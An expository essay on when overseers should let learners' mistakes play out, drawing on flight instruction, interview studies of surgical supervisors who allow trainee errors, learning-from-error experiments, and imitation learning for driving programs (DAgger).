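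The FAA cautions that slower learners who receive too much help and encouragement may come to feel incompetent. Fear of mistakes can also be a problem. In AOPA's *Making Lemonade*, the instructor Leisha Bell recalls students who thought the slightest error might kill them. She found it helpful to remind them that their instructor was in the same aircraft and would not let them do anything unsafe. This reassurance frees students to make mistakes only if they trust the instructor to step in.

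Another instructor quoted there, Brittney Miculka, started to shut down the wrong engine shortly before a test for flying twin-engined aircraft. Miculka's own instructor had been waiting for this to happen, thinking that a student who made the mistake once would probably never repeat it. The story shows why experienced instructors value such mistakes, but it is the recollection of someone who became an instructor, and pilots who made the same mistake twice are less likely to tell such stories.

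Most of the errors that instructors are advised to allow are less dangerous than the situations in which the BGA tells them to take over. Flying's *Student Pilots Learning From Mistakes Is Part of Process* recommends allowing mistakes that neither compromise safety nor break regulations, such as failing to study an airport diagram. Midwest Flyer's *The Balancing Act* advises taking over earlier when the "disaster factor" is high, so an instructor can accept a poor manoeuvre over ground landmarks but not a poor landing. Its advice also depends on the surroundings, since a 10,000-foot runway leaves more options than a gravel strip. The BGA wants instructors to prompt a student who is practising no more than necessary.

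The FAA's advice conflicts with the BGA's when a student makes a dangerous kind of error that the instructor can still easily correct. For example, a student high above the airfield might mistake a spiral dive for a spin. Under the FAA's advice, the instructor could let the speed build for a moment so that the student notices the wrong recovery, which gives the student practice in recognising a mistake. Under the BGA's, the instructor should take over at once and demonstrate, which avoids any suggestion that the mistake was acceptable.

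Part of the difference may come from the aircraft. A powered aircraft can usually abandon a bad landing, add power and try again. The FAA points out that a glider without an engine cannot, so an error on the approach leaves its instructor with fewer ways to recover. That would justify earlier take-overs near the ground, though it does little to justify them in a spiral dive at altitude.

No controlled study appears to have measured when flight instructors take over, or whether students become better pilots if their instructors wait longer. No one appears to have published accident figures from before and after the BGA changed its take-over advice either, though such figures can be collected. In *Safe Winch Launches*, Browning counted 5 British winch accidents involving death or serious injury in the seven years from 2006, when the BGA began a programme to teach safer launching, compared with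 21 in the previous seven. That programme began a decade before the take-over guidelines, so its apparent success is not evidence for them.

### Letting errors run in a simulator

Instructors can let errors run much further in a simulator. Practising a launch failure in a real glider can injure people. The AAIB's *Grob G103C Twin Acro, G-CFWC* (2023), a UK accident report, describes a practice winch failure that ended in a stall and two serious injuries. In a simulator, a student can make the same low, slow turn and watch it end in a crash. The harm, *H*, is close to zero, so the instructor has no safety reason to intervene.

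According to the BGA, an instructor can stop a simulator at any point to explain something, and a student can repeat an exercise many times, cheaply and in any weather. In a simulation of the annotated winch accident, for example, the instructor could pause at 42 knots, ask what was wrong, and then let it continue to show what happens without a correction. The FAA recommends that students be able to perform a task successfully in the simulator before they try it in an aircraft.

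A simulator removes the danger, but the instructor still has to explain each failure or make sure that the student has understood it, because a student who makes the same error twenty times without noticing is practising a mistake. Calm practice may also leave a student unprepared for real alarm. The Cessna pilot had recovered correctly from a stall at a safe height earlier in the same flight, but still pulled back on the controls when the ground was close.

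Simulators could also help instructors learn how late they can take over. An instructor could let simulated students go further into a bad approach each time before taking over, until recovery fails. Few instructors can safely learn this limit in an aircraft, although the FAA's advice depends on their knowing it. Simulators would also make the missing experiment possible. Some students would have instructors who take over early, others would have instructors who wait, and all of them would later face the same unexpected emergency alone.

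## Hospital supervisors who let trainees fail

Some senior doctors let trainees (qualified doctors learning a specialty) make mistakes on patients so that the trainees learn from them. A flight instructor who steps in too late may die in the crash, but when a surgeon steps in too late, the harm falls on the patient, who usually doesn't know that the surgeon was waiting. Klasen, a surgeon who has let trainees fail in this way, brings together several interview studies of the practice in *Allowing Failure as an Unspoken Pedagogy in Residency Training* (2024).

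For the first study, published in 2020, Klasen, Driessen, Teunissen and Lingard interviewed 19 supervisors from 11 institutions in Switzerland and Canada, in fields including surgery, emergency medicine and psychiatry. By the researchers' definition, a supervisor allows a failure if they see a mistake coming and could intervene, but choose not to because they think the trainee will gain more than the patient may lose. Seventeen supervisors said they sometimes let trainees fail in order to teach them. The other two denied it but described cases that fit the definition.

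The supervisors recounted 79 failures, some from their own training, but only 48 met the definition of a permitted failure. Atkinson and Smink's accompanying editorial, *Allowing failure so trainees can thrive*, overstates the number by describing all 79 as permitted.

Most of the 48 failures were small. Trainees put a needle in at the wrong angle, ordered the wrong scan, gave too much or too little of a drug, or questioned a patient badly. The possible consequences included pain, bleeding, repeated punctures, overly deep sedation and delays in treatment. One supervisor estimated letting a trainee fail about once a week.

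In one case, a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, needed a little vitamin K to reverse part of its effect. The trainee proposed 10 milligrams. The supervisor knew this was far too much but told her to go ahead. The next day's clotting test was well outside the target range, but the situation was not urgent, and the supervisor said it caused the patient no problem.

In another case, the patient was harmed. During keyhole surgery, a surgeon warned a trainee to avoid the blood vessels in the abdominal wall, saw that he was not avoiding them, and let him continue. The surgeon knew how to close the wound. The patient was left with pain and a haematoma, a pool of blood in the tissue.

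The most troubling case involved two caesareans on consecutive nights. On the first, an obstetrician saw a trainee reaching into the womb in a way that could not get the baby out, let her try, and then took over. The next night the same trainee misjudged how the baby was lying, and the obstetrician again let her fail for about 20 seconds before taking over. The obstetrician did not mention how the mothers and babies fared. Klasen writes that she changed her mind about this case after having a child.

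These accounts are weak evidence that the practice is safe. The supervisors who took the risk reported the outcomes themselves, and most of them already knew Klasen. A supervisor whose patient had died after they let a trainee fail would have had good reason not to volunteer.

### What makes supervisors wait or step in

In *It depends* (2022), Klasen and the same colleagues returned to the 19 interviews to ask how supervisors decide whether to let a trainee fail. They found that the patient, the trainee, the supervisor and the setting all influence the decision.

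Supervisors put the patient first and allowed less failure if the patient was unstable, frail or a child. One supervisor would let a trainee continue an emergency endoscopy, a camera examination of the gut, while the patient was stable, but would finish it personally if the heart rate rose or the blood pressure fell. This rule resembles the fixed triggers that British gliding instructors use.

The other influences could work in either direction. Supervisors generally gave more room to trainees they knew and trusted, and one surgeon would give less room to a reckless "Rambo". But the obstetrician described the caesarean trainee as very self-confident and thought the trainee learned a lot from failing. Overconfidence makes a mistake more dangerous but also makes the lesson more valuable, so it can be a reason either to step in or to hold back.

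Tiredness could also make supervisors either less or more willing to let a trainee fail. One supervisor said that after three or four hours' sleep they lacked the nerves to do so and deal with the aftermath. Another, exhausted by a difficult operation in the middle of a busy night, let a trainee try a method that the supervisor had never seen and could imagine going wrong. It caused a complication that they had to repair, though the patient was "fine in the end, fortunately". The supervisor later wondered whether she had simply given up, in which case she held back because she was tired rather than to teach the trainee.

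Supervisors wanted experienced nurses present, enough time for the procedure and time to talk afterwards. A rushed department has less margin for error, and the trainee learns less if nobody can discuss what happened.

Klasen and her colleagues could not build a model that predicted decisions from these influences. Supervisors might allow a failure one day and prevent it the next in what looked like the same situation. Many described the choice as a gut feeling that they had never examined before the interview. The researchers eventually dropped the word "deliberately" from their definition. This makes the 48 cases harder to interpret, because a supervisor who hesitated may sincerely remember holding back in order to teach.

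Data on actual operations also suggest that a supervisor's habits matter. Atkinson and Smink cite an analysis of more than 7,000 operations in which the best predictor of a trainee's autonomy was how well the trainee performed, followed by how much guidance the supervising surgeon typically gave. Autonomy is broader than permission to fail, but the finding suggests that a trainee's chances to make mistakes depend partly on who is supervising.

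### "Whatever you cut, I can fix it"

The 2020 study takes its title from a surgeon's remark that supervisors should wait to intervene only if they can repair the damage, which is the main condition for waiting. The surgeon made an exception for the portal vein, the large vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver. If a trainee cut this vein, the surgeon might not be able to fix it, and it would be "game over for all of us".

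Whether damage can be repaired depends on the patient as well as the supervisor's skill. Another surgeon would probably let a trainee cut an artery without sealing it properly while removing an appendix if the patient was 18 and could tolerate losing 150 millilitres of blood, but would not do this with a five-year-old. That loss is about 3 per cent of a typical adult's blood, but more than 10 per cent of a small child's.

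A surgeon can deliberately pass up the last chance to stop a trainee from cutting an artery, because the artery can be repaired and there is still time to stop the bleeding before it becomes dangerous. A flight instructor near the ground lacks this option and has to act before the aircraft hits anything. In 22 of the accounts, supervisors let a failure begin and then stepped in to limit the consequences. If the supervisor leaves the repair to the trainee, the trainee also practises recovering from a mistake.

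Supervisors who let trainees fail risk overrating their own ability to repair the harm. Klasen notes that some spoke as though they could fix anything, which she considers almost certainly wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor allows one failure a week for 45 weeks a year and can fully repair the harm from 99 out of 100. Over 20 years, that makes 900 failures and nine patients with lasting damage. The supervisor would see such a case only about once every two years, so they could blame each one on bad luck.

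Some of the failures that supervisors allow unfold over hours. Klasen and another team interviewed 21 paediatricians at a US children's hospital, 19 of whom said they intentionally allowed failure. Their examples included a delayed scan that put off draining an abscess by about 18 hours, and a child who needed more help with breathing but did not go to intensive care overnight. A surgeon sees bleeding at once, but a patient on a ward can get worse between checks, so a supervisor who lets a treatment plan run has to decide when to look again and what would make them step in.

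### What trainees know

Klasen and the original team also interviewed 15 trainees from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and Canada. Many believed that supervisors had let them fail, especially in practical procedures such as placing an epidural (an injection near the spinal cord to block pain). But none reported a supervisor telling them so, and some could not tell whether it had happened. None of the US paediatricians interviewed said that they told trainees either.

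Trainees said they had learned practical lessons, such as finding a better angle for a needle and not giving up so quickly. They also thought that failures were memorable. One believed that the worse the consequences for the patient, the better the trainee learns. If so, the failures that supervisors can most easily justify, those that harm patients least, also teach the least. But these are trainees' impressions of their own learning, and only controlled experiments can show whether errors improve later performance.

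Failure could be very distressing for trainees, who described guilt, shame and anger whether or not a supervisor had allowed it. One felt bad for about a month, while colleagues made jokes and the department held a conference about the case. In an older survey of 114 junior doctors, which Klasen reviews, 81 per cent felt remorse and 72 per cent felt guilt about a significant mistake they had made. Those who accepted responsibility were more likely to learn from the mistake, but also more distressed.

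A supervisor who lets a trainee fail shares responsibility for the failure. A trainee who doesn't know that the supervisor allowed it may feel entirely to blame for an injury the supervisor foresaw. Trainees who suspect it have to guess the supervisor's reasons. Those in the study thought well of supervisors who stayed to help and spoke respectfully, but suspected others of being lazy or wanting to humiliate them.

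One paediatrician saw no value in admitting to having let a trainee fail, and most supervisors avoided even the word "failure" in case it hurt the trainee. Klasen suggests that trainees who were told might also stop trusting a supervisor to step in. She still recommends telling them afterwards, explaining why the supervisor let them fail, and discussing how they feel as well as what went wrong technically.

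Supervisors have another good reason to tell trainees that they let a mistake happen. The British Gliding Association warns that a learner may take an overseer's silence as approval. A trainee who later hears "I saw that, and I let it happen" learns that the silence wasn't approval. Klasen had this experience while removing part of a patient's bowel. She put too much tissue in a clamp, and it bled when she cut. The more experienced colleague assisting her agreed that it had been too much. She asked why he had said nothing, and he replied that she had learned it better this way. If she hadn't asked, she might have thought that he had missed it too.

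Telling trainees does not guarantee that they learn the lesson. Atkinson and Smink advise supervisors to ask trainees afterwards what they learned, because some may remember little except feeling incompetent.

### The patient who did not agree

The main ethical objection to letting trainees fail is that the patient risks pain or injury while the trainee and the trainee's future patients benefit. Patients in a teaching hospital may well accept that a beginner will treat them under supervision, but they would reasonably expect the supervisor to stop any mistake the supervisor sees coming. Agreeing to treatment by a trainee is therefore different from agreeing to a mistake the supervisor chose to allow.

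How supervisors choose patients strengthens the objection. An emergency doctor in the first study would use the method with a tolerant patient but not with an anxious or annoyed one. Some paediatricians allowed more failure when the parents were easygoing, and one thought there might be more room for it when no family was present. They were especially reluctant to let trainees say the wrong thing to parents, because it could damage trust, yet some accepted a badly angled needle in a child's spine. Sparing anxious families more stress is considerate, but it means the risk falls on the patients least likely to complain, who haven't consented to it just by being tolerant.

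Atkinson and Smink reply that error is inevitable. Doctors who never make a mistake under supervision will make their first one when nobody is there to limit the damage. On this view, protecting today's patient from every error may cause greater harm later. One of the US paediatricians made the same argument, because each trainee will eventually be responsible for thousands of patients. Trainees feel the conflict too. In *Building bridges in the emergency room*, a junior doctor who wanted more chances to work alone admitted that this would sometimes be bad for the patient.

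The strength of this reply depends on how much harm an allowed failure prevents. Suppose each one lowers the chance of a serious unsupervised injury by 1 in 100. A hundred patients would then have to accept a small, repairable injury to spare one later patient a serious one. Many people might agree to that if asked, but few would if the figure were 1 in 10,000.

Klasen's studies rely on recollection and do not measure whether allowed failures improved later performance. Atkinson and Smink cite a 2018 randomised trial that did measure skill. In it, 14 medical students learned to join blood vessels, half under total supervision and half with more autonomy. The group with more autonomy worked faster and equally well. But the trial tested independence rather than allowed failure, and speed in an exercise is weak evidence of safety with patients.

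The reply also does not show that supervisors need to allow failures they could prevent. Trainees make plenty of mistakes that nobody foresees, and they can practise recovering from those. They can also make mistakes in simulations, which a participant in *First Contact With Care Through Clinical Simulation in Nursing Students* preferred to making them in the hospital. Simulation may not reproduce the feel of a needle hitting bone, so the case for allowing failure on patients is strongest when trainees cannot learn the lesson any other way.

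Asking patients for consent beforehand would answer much of the objection. Klasen accepts that respecting patients' autonomy requires informing them and letting them decide, but thinks that spelling this out would be unrealistic and might destroy their trust. One trainee suggested telling patients that they are in a teaching hospital and that doctors make mistakes. This would prepare them for errors, but not for a supervisor deciding to let one happen.

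Afterwards, doctors may tell the patient about the injury but not that someone allowed it. Klasen did this herself after supervising an experienced trainee who was removing a gallbladder. She had warned the trainee that the patient's fatty liver would tear easily, but said nothing when the trainee pulled too hard. The liver's surface tore and bled slightly, the trainee dealt with it well, and the patient went home after two days, which is usual for that operation. They told the patient about the tear, but Klasen did not say that she had let it happen, because she feared that the patient would lose trust in the surgeons or the health system.

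Her fear may have been justified, but it is also a reason to doubt that the patient would have agreed. Her studies include no patient interviews that could settle this. One hospital chief let her continue the research only if she did not use the method there or involve patients in studying it.

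## Experiments on whether people learn more from their own mistakes

Supervisors who let trainees fail believe that people learn more from carrying a mistake through than from being stopped partway. Psychologists have tested parts of this belief, mostly with tasks in which mistakes waste time but do no other harm.

Experiments on whether people learn more from their own mistakes need to measure performance after training as well as during it, because the group that does better during training can do worse afterwards. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) describes a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three movements. Some practised one movement at a time, while others practised all three in random order. The first group did better during practice, but the second did better on a later test. An instructor who judges teaching methods by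 performance during lessons could therefore choose the worse one.

### A computer tutor that could wait

The most direct comparison of early and late correction comes from Corbett and Anderson (1990), in *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*. They used a computer tutor for the programming language LISP, which checked each symbol a student typed against the steps of a correct solution. Because the program could detect an error the moment it occurred, the researchers could control exactly when students heard about it. They compared four versions:

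- **Immediate correction:** the tutor interrupted, explained the error, deleted it and made the student try again.
- **Flagging:** the tutor put the error in bold type, and the student decided when to fix it.
- **Help on request:** the tutor did nothing until the student asked, then pointed out the first error in the code.
- **No help:** students could test their code but got no advice, and could eventually give up and see a correct solution.

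The first version amounts to a take-over, and flagging is a prompt.

In the 1990 experiment, 55 students worked through two introductory lessons. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues reported a second experiment in *Cognitive Tutors* (1995). It used five lessons, which ended with much harder material.

| Version | Two easy lessons: test score | Two easy lessons: minutes per exercise | Five lessons: test score |
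|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | 55% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Flagging | 75% | 3.9 | 55% |
| Help on request | 75% | 4.5 | 58% |
| No help | 70% | 4.5 | 43% |

On the easy lessons, the immediate-correction group scored 20 points below two of the other groups. The difference favored waiting but was not statistically significant. Some students had dropped out or missed classes, which left the groups poorly matched, and the differences were still not significant after the researchers adjusted for ability. With about 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

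Corbett and Anderson predicted that on harder exercises the timing of help would change how long students took but not how much they learned. The second experiment matched this prediction for the three groups that could get help. Their test scores did not differ significantly, but the immediate-correction group finished the exercises fastest, followed by the flagging group and then the help-on-request group. Students without help took about three times as long as the fastest group and scored worst. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) describes the same pattern.

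The help-on-request group is the best test of letting mistakes play out, because in 90 per cent of exercises its members finished a draft before asking for help. An error at the start could therefore affect everything they wrote after it. They took longer than the students whom the tutor interrupted and learned about as much.

The poor scores of the students without help probably have little to do with timing. These students left a quarter of the exercises unsolved and scored about a quarter below the other groups' average on the test. Anderson and colleagues conclude that test performance depends mainly on which exercises a student solves and understands, regardless of how the student got there. If so, an overseer can let a mistake play out without much loss of learning, provided the learner eventually gets the task right.

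Weaker students lost more by working without help. In the first experiment, students who differed by 10 points in ability differed by about 7 points on the test when they were corrected immediately, but by about 13 points when they had no help. Students without help also rated the exercises the easiest and were the most confident that they had learned the material, yet their confidence had no significant relationship to their scores. They may have assumed their work was correct because the computer gave no feedback.

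### Skills that immediate correction leaves out

The LISP tests measured whether students could write a program, not whether they could find the fault in one that doesn't work. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, accept that immediate correction saves time in learning to write programs but deprives students of practice in debugging. They cite a 1995 experiment by Reiser and colleagues, in which students who learned by exploring became better at debugging than students who received immediate correction. Only students with a strong background in mathematics and programming showed this benefit.

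Lewis and Anderson found a similar pattern in an older experiment that used an adventure game. Players who learned of their errors at once got better at choosing the right move, while those who found out later got better at noticing that something had gone wrong.

So the value of waiting depends on what the overseer wants to teach. Immediate correction may be the quickest way to teach a student pilot how to make a normal landing, but not how to notice a bad approach and recover from it.

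The tutor's designers eventually compromised with programs that still signalled each error at once but no longer explained it or showed how to fix it. They had noticed that good human tutors do much the same, for example by pausing slightly before saying "ok", which gives the student a chance to find the error. Signalling alone works as long as the student can recover from the error unaided, and it takes far less time than letting the error play out.

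### Telling learners to expect mistakes

In error management training, the trainer goes further and encourages mistakes. People learning software, for example, get some basic information and then a set of difficult tasks, with no instructions for solving them. The trainer tells them things like "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" and doesn't help when they go wrong. The comparison group usually follows step-by-step instructions designed to prevent errors.

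Keith and Frese combined 24 studies of error management training, with 2,183 participants. On average, the training raised performance by 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical trainee would outperform about 67 per cent of people who trained another way. Trainees had no significant advantage during the training itself. On later tests, their advantage was small (0.20 standard deviations) when the tasks resembled those in training, but 0.80 when the tasks needed a new solution, enough for a typical trainee to outperform about 79 per cent of the comparison group.

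The difference makes sense, because step-by-step instructions teach a procedure directly, so people who only have to repeat it have little to gain from struggling. The instructions no longer apply when a new problem comes up, but people who have already been stuck have practised working out what went wrong, planning another attempt and controlling their frustration. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that error management training increased these habits.

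The average of 0.44 still overstates what mistakes contribute, because people in error management training also explore more freely than people who follow instructions. When studies compared this training with exploration alone, where trainees had the same freedom but no encouragement to make errors, the advantage shrank to 0.19. Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues' *Integrating Errors into the Training Process* reports one such experiment with 87 people learning a computer program, in which error management training beat both exploration alone and step-by-step instruction. But nobody stopped the exploration groups from making mistakes either, so the smaller figure measures the effect of telling people that errors are welcome. An instructor can do that without waiting longer before taking over.

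Where a study tested people on tasks of different difficulty, Keith and Frese also counted only the hardest, since their theory was mainly about those. This probably favours the method. But 11 of the 24 studies were unpublished, so the average is less likely to be missing disappointing results.

Two experiments clearly showed the opposite. In one, people learned to search an electronic database, and those who followed instructions did better by three-quarters of a standard deviation. A database returns a list of results whether the search was good or bad, so beginners may not realise they have made a mistake. Across all the studies, error management training had a significant benefit only when the task itself made errors visible, although the difference between these tasks and others fell just short of statistical significance.

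Learners may not have to make the mistakes themselves. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters studied accounts of real incidents. One group read about commanders who had made errors, such as underestimating the resources they needed, and the other read success stories. The first group later spotted more problems in new scenarios. If this result holds up, a flight school or hospital could get some of the benefit of mistakes by having learners study its old accident reports.

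### Attempting a problem before being taught

Teachers can also let students fail before explaining anything, an approach called "productive failure". Students work on a problem they don't yet know how to solve, and the teacher then uses their attempts to explain the right method. For example, students might try to invent a measure of how consistently a footballer scores before they learn about standard deviation.

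A meta-analysis of 166 comparisons from 53 studies found that students who tried the problem first understood the concept better, and applied it better to new problems, than students who had the lesson first. The average advantage was 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups carried out the procedure itself about equally well (a difference of −0.03). Error management training similarly helps most when learners have to go beyond what they practised.

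The advantage was larger when students worked in groups, when there was evidence that they had produced several different solutions, and when the teacher built the lesson on those solutions. Children in the second to fifth grades, roughly ages 7 to 11, instead did very slightly better with the lesson first, perhaps because they know too little for their attempts to be useful. The lesson-first order also had a small advantage for general skills such as designing a fair experiment, where students may not be able to tell which of their actions were failures.

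About half of the comparisons were not fully randomised. Whole classes followed one order or the other, sometimes with different teachers. These comparisons showed larger benefits than the randomised ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. One of the meta-analysis's two authors also developed productive failure. The paper's most optimistic estimate, 0.87, corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. The correction more than doubles the effect, which is odd. The method uses only statistically significant results and tends to overestimate the effect when effects vary between studies, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

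Both groups of students got the lesson, so these experiments support failure followed by an explanation. They don't support letting a trainee fail and then walking away. The teachers had also planned for the failure, and the whole class was ready to discuss it. A surgeon who has just stopped a bleed in the middle of the night may find such a discussion harder to arrange.

### Whether constant guidance does harm

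Research on physical skills seemed to offer a stronger argument against stepping in too often. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that people who get feedback after every attempt do better during practice but come to depend on the feedback, so they do worse once it stops. A well-known 1990 paper by Winstein and Schmidt supported this with experiments in which people learned better when they got feedback on only some of their attempts.

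The proposed mechanism is plausible. Corbett and colleagues, discussing a similar experiment from 1989, point out that someone who hears the result of each movement can succeed by slightly adjusting the previous one. Without feedback, the person needs a lasting sense of what the right movement feels like. A student pilot who relies on an instructor's hints may be in the same position as the person who hears each result.

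Textbooks present the hypothesis that less frequent feedback improves motor learning as a basic principle, but the evidence for it is weak. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, analysed 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of less frequent feedback during practice, immediately afterwards or after a delay. They also estimated that the studies were far too small to detect the effects being tested.

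*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* had a preregistered analysis plan and used effects that could be calculated from 37 studies, with 1,145 participants. Less frequent feedback gave an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations immediately after practice and 0.21 about a day later. The increase is in the direction that the guidance hypothesis predicts, but it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.47). Constant guidance may do some harm, but decades of experiments have not established whether it does.

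Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) had already found the predicted reversal only with certain laboratory tasks and extensive practice. But since less feedback generally did no harm, they argued that instructors need not comment on every attempt. This is useful to an overseer who wants to stay quiet for a while, even if silence doesn't improve learning.

Newer experiments have not settled the question. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024), people practised a balance task with feedback on none, 33 per cent, 67 per cent or all of their attempts, and only the 67 per cent group improved. The researchers interpreted this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but the result does not fit the hypothesis well, because the 33 per cent group had even less guidance to depend on and did not improve. A 2020 golf-putting experiment, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback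 frequency have trivial effects on learning*, reached the opposite conclusion.

Another possibility is to let learners decide when they want feedback. *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 studies with 1,147 participants. Choosing when to get feedback made no significant difference during practice but improved performance on later tests. However, McKay et al. (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, examined learner-controlled practice more broadly and concluded that the published results were biased and that the real benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. Combining published experiments again, as the 2025 analysis did, cannot correct for the ones that researchers never published. The LISP students are another reason for caution, because they hardly asked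 for help when the choice was theirs.

There is better evidence that feedback can wait when people are learning facts. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, review experiments in which people remembered the right answers to multiple-choice questions better when they received them after a delay of 15 seconds to four days. This is mildly reassuring for a flight instructor who saves an explanation until after landing. But unlike a wrong answer in a quiz, a bad turn can make the rest of an approach harder. A late explanation also works only if the learner can still remember the situation. Corbett and colleagues think immediate feedback did better in the adventure game because players found it hard to reconstruct the position they had been in.

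### Learners who do better without errors

An older tradition holds that teachers should prevent mistakes altogether. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that errors could suppress behaviour but taught nothing, and Albert Bandura wrote that learners should be "spared the costs and pain of faulty effort".

In the 1960s Herbert Terrace showed that errors are not always necessary for learning. He trained pigeons to peck a red key and leave a green one alone. With the usual method, a pigeon pecks the wrong key many times before it learns that doing so brings no food. Terrace instead introduced the green key at the very start of training, at first dark and only for a moment, then gradually brighter and for longer. These pigeons learned the difference while hardly ever pecking the wrong key.

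Psychologists later applied this "errorless learning" to people with damaged memories. In a 1994 experiment, Baddeley and Wilson taught lists of words to people with amnesia and people with normal memories. Participants either guessed each word from its first letters before hearing the answer or heard the answer straight away. Those with amnesia remembered considerably more when they had not guessed, and avoiding guesses helped them much more than it helped people with normal memories.

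The usual explanation is that a healthy person remembers both the guess and the fact that it was wrong. Someone with severe amnesia may keep only the guess, which then feels familiar and comes to mind more easily the next time, making the same error more likely. The FAA warns instructors against letting students practise mistakes because of a much milder form of this danger.

Errorless learning therefore suits people who cannot remember which of their answers were wrong, especially when there is one right answer to learn. But in a later German trial, people with dementia relearned everyday tasks about equally well by errorless practice and by trial and error.

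Most trainee pilots and doctors have good memories, so these results don't justify protecting them from every error. But a beginner who is too overloaded to notice a mistake, or to take in an explanation of it, may briefly be in a similar position to someone with a poor memory. It would make sense to correct such a learner early and leave the instructive mistakes until later, though no experiment described here tests this directly.

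### From cheap failures to dangerous ones

The experiments give little support to the general claim that people learn more from a mistake carried through than from one cut short. When learners will repeat a procedure much as taught, prompt correction works as well and takes less time. The case for letting mistakes play out is stronger when learners will face new problems, but it depends on whether they can see the error and whether somebody explains it or helps them reach the right answer. In the rule for when to wait, *L*, the value of the lesson, may therefore be close to zero for a routine skill and considerable for recovering from trouble.

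Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which failure does little harm. Of the 24 studies of error management training, 21 taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used decision-making tasks on a computer. The productive-failure studies mostly took place in mathematics and science lessons. Participants did not have to fear a crash or an injured patient, and such fear could change the result. A frightening mistake may be more memorable, as some trainee doctors believe, or it may leave the learner too upset to think about its cause. The experimenters also had no reason to step in before the end, so they did not test how a flight instructor or surgeon should decide how much further to let a dangerous error go.

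Corbett and colleagues describe SHERLOCK, a simulator that the US Air Force commissioned to train technicians to find faults in electronic test equipment. It offered advice when technicians asked for it but generally gave no immediate feedback on their actions. After 20 to 25 hours of practice, novices had nearly caught up with experienced technicians, a gain that the evaluators equated with about four years on the job. The comparison group carried on with normal work, so the trial cannot separate the effect of making mistakes from the effect of getting far more practice. But the technicians made their mistakes on simulated equipment, where the worst outcome was lost time. The experiments as a whole give an overseer much better grounds for arranging low-stakes failures like these than for allowing a failure on a patient or in an aircraft close to the ground.

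## Training a driving program by imitation and correction

Programs that learn to drive only by imitating recordings of a good driver often drive badly. Between 2010 and 2023, researchers explained why and developed methods in which the program drives, makes mistakes and receives corrections. These methods differ in how far they let a mistake go and in what the program learns from somebody taking over.

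### How small errors compound

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of an expert who always keeps to the middle of the lane. A small steering error puts the car 20 centimetres too far left. The recordings contain few examples from that position, so the program is more likely to err again, which takes the car further left. Soon the car reaches a part of the road that no recording covers.

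Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, each of which can cost at most 1, and the program picks the wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert gets into. The program's expected cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

*εT²*

The program has *T* chances to make a mistake, each with probability *ε*, and one mistake can spoil up to *T* steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most *εT*². With an error rate of 1 per cent and a drive of 100 steps, this bound is 0.01 × 100², or 100. A drive of 100 steps can't have more than 100 spoiled steps anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the program copies the expert correctly 99 times out of 100.

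This bound is a worst case. A car that never recovered from its first mistake would spend on average about 37 of the 100 steps off course, which is well below the bound but far more than the one bad step that a 1 per cent error rate seems to imply. More recordings of good driving may not help much, because they mostly show the same well-driven stretches of road.

### Letting the learner drive while the expert labels

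Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation". It works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a program on the recording.
2. The program drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action that they would have taken, but the car does not carry out that action.
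3. The engineers add these new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new program on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep whichever version drives best.

If the program drifts towards the kerb in step 2, it keeps drifting, but the data now include the view from beside the kerb and the expert's answer, "steer right". The next version can copy that example if it ends up in the same position.

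With DAgger, the extra cost can grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T²*. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives perfectly from then on. Imagine that the expert drives the whole route, then that the program drives the first step and the expert the rest, then that the program drives the first two steps, and so on until the program drives all of them. Each change hands one more step to the program. It adds at most *u*, and only if the program chooses differently from the expert, which happens with probability *ε*. After *T* changes, the extra cost is at most

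*uεT*

If the expert could always recover from a mistake at a cost of 3, the bound for the same error rate and drive would be 3 × 0.01 × 100, or 3.

In this better result, the error rate *ε* now refers to the situations that the program itself reaches, so one program has to learn the right action both in the middle of the lane and beside the kerb. The result also requires enough rounds of training, and its proof assumes strong convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack.

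The most important condition is that the expert could recover quickly from the program's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is again *εT²*. The surgeon who would let a trainee make only cuts the surgeon could repair applied a similar condition.

### Results from three tests

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the middle of the track. The program received an image of the screen shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering angle five times a second. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and the researchers counted falls per lap over 20 rounds.

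The program that only copied the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from the expert to the program, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. At five decisions a second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes.

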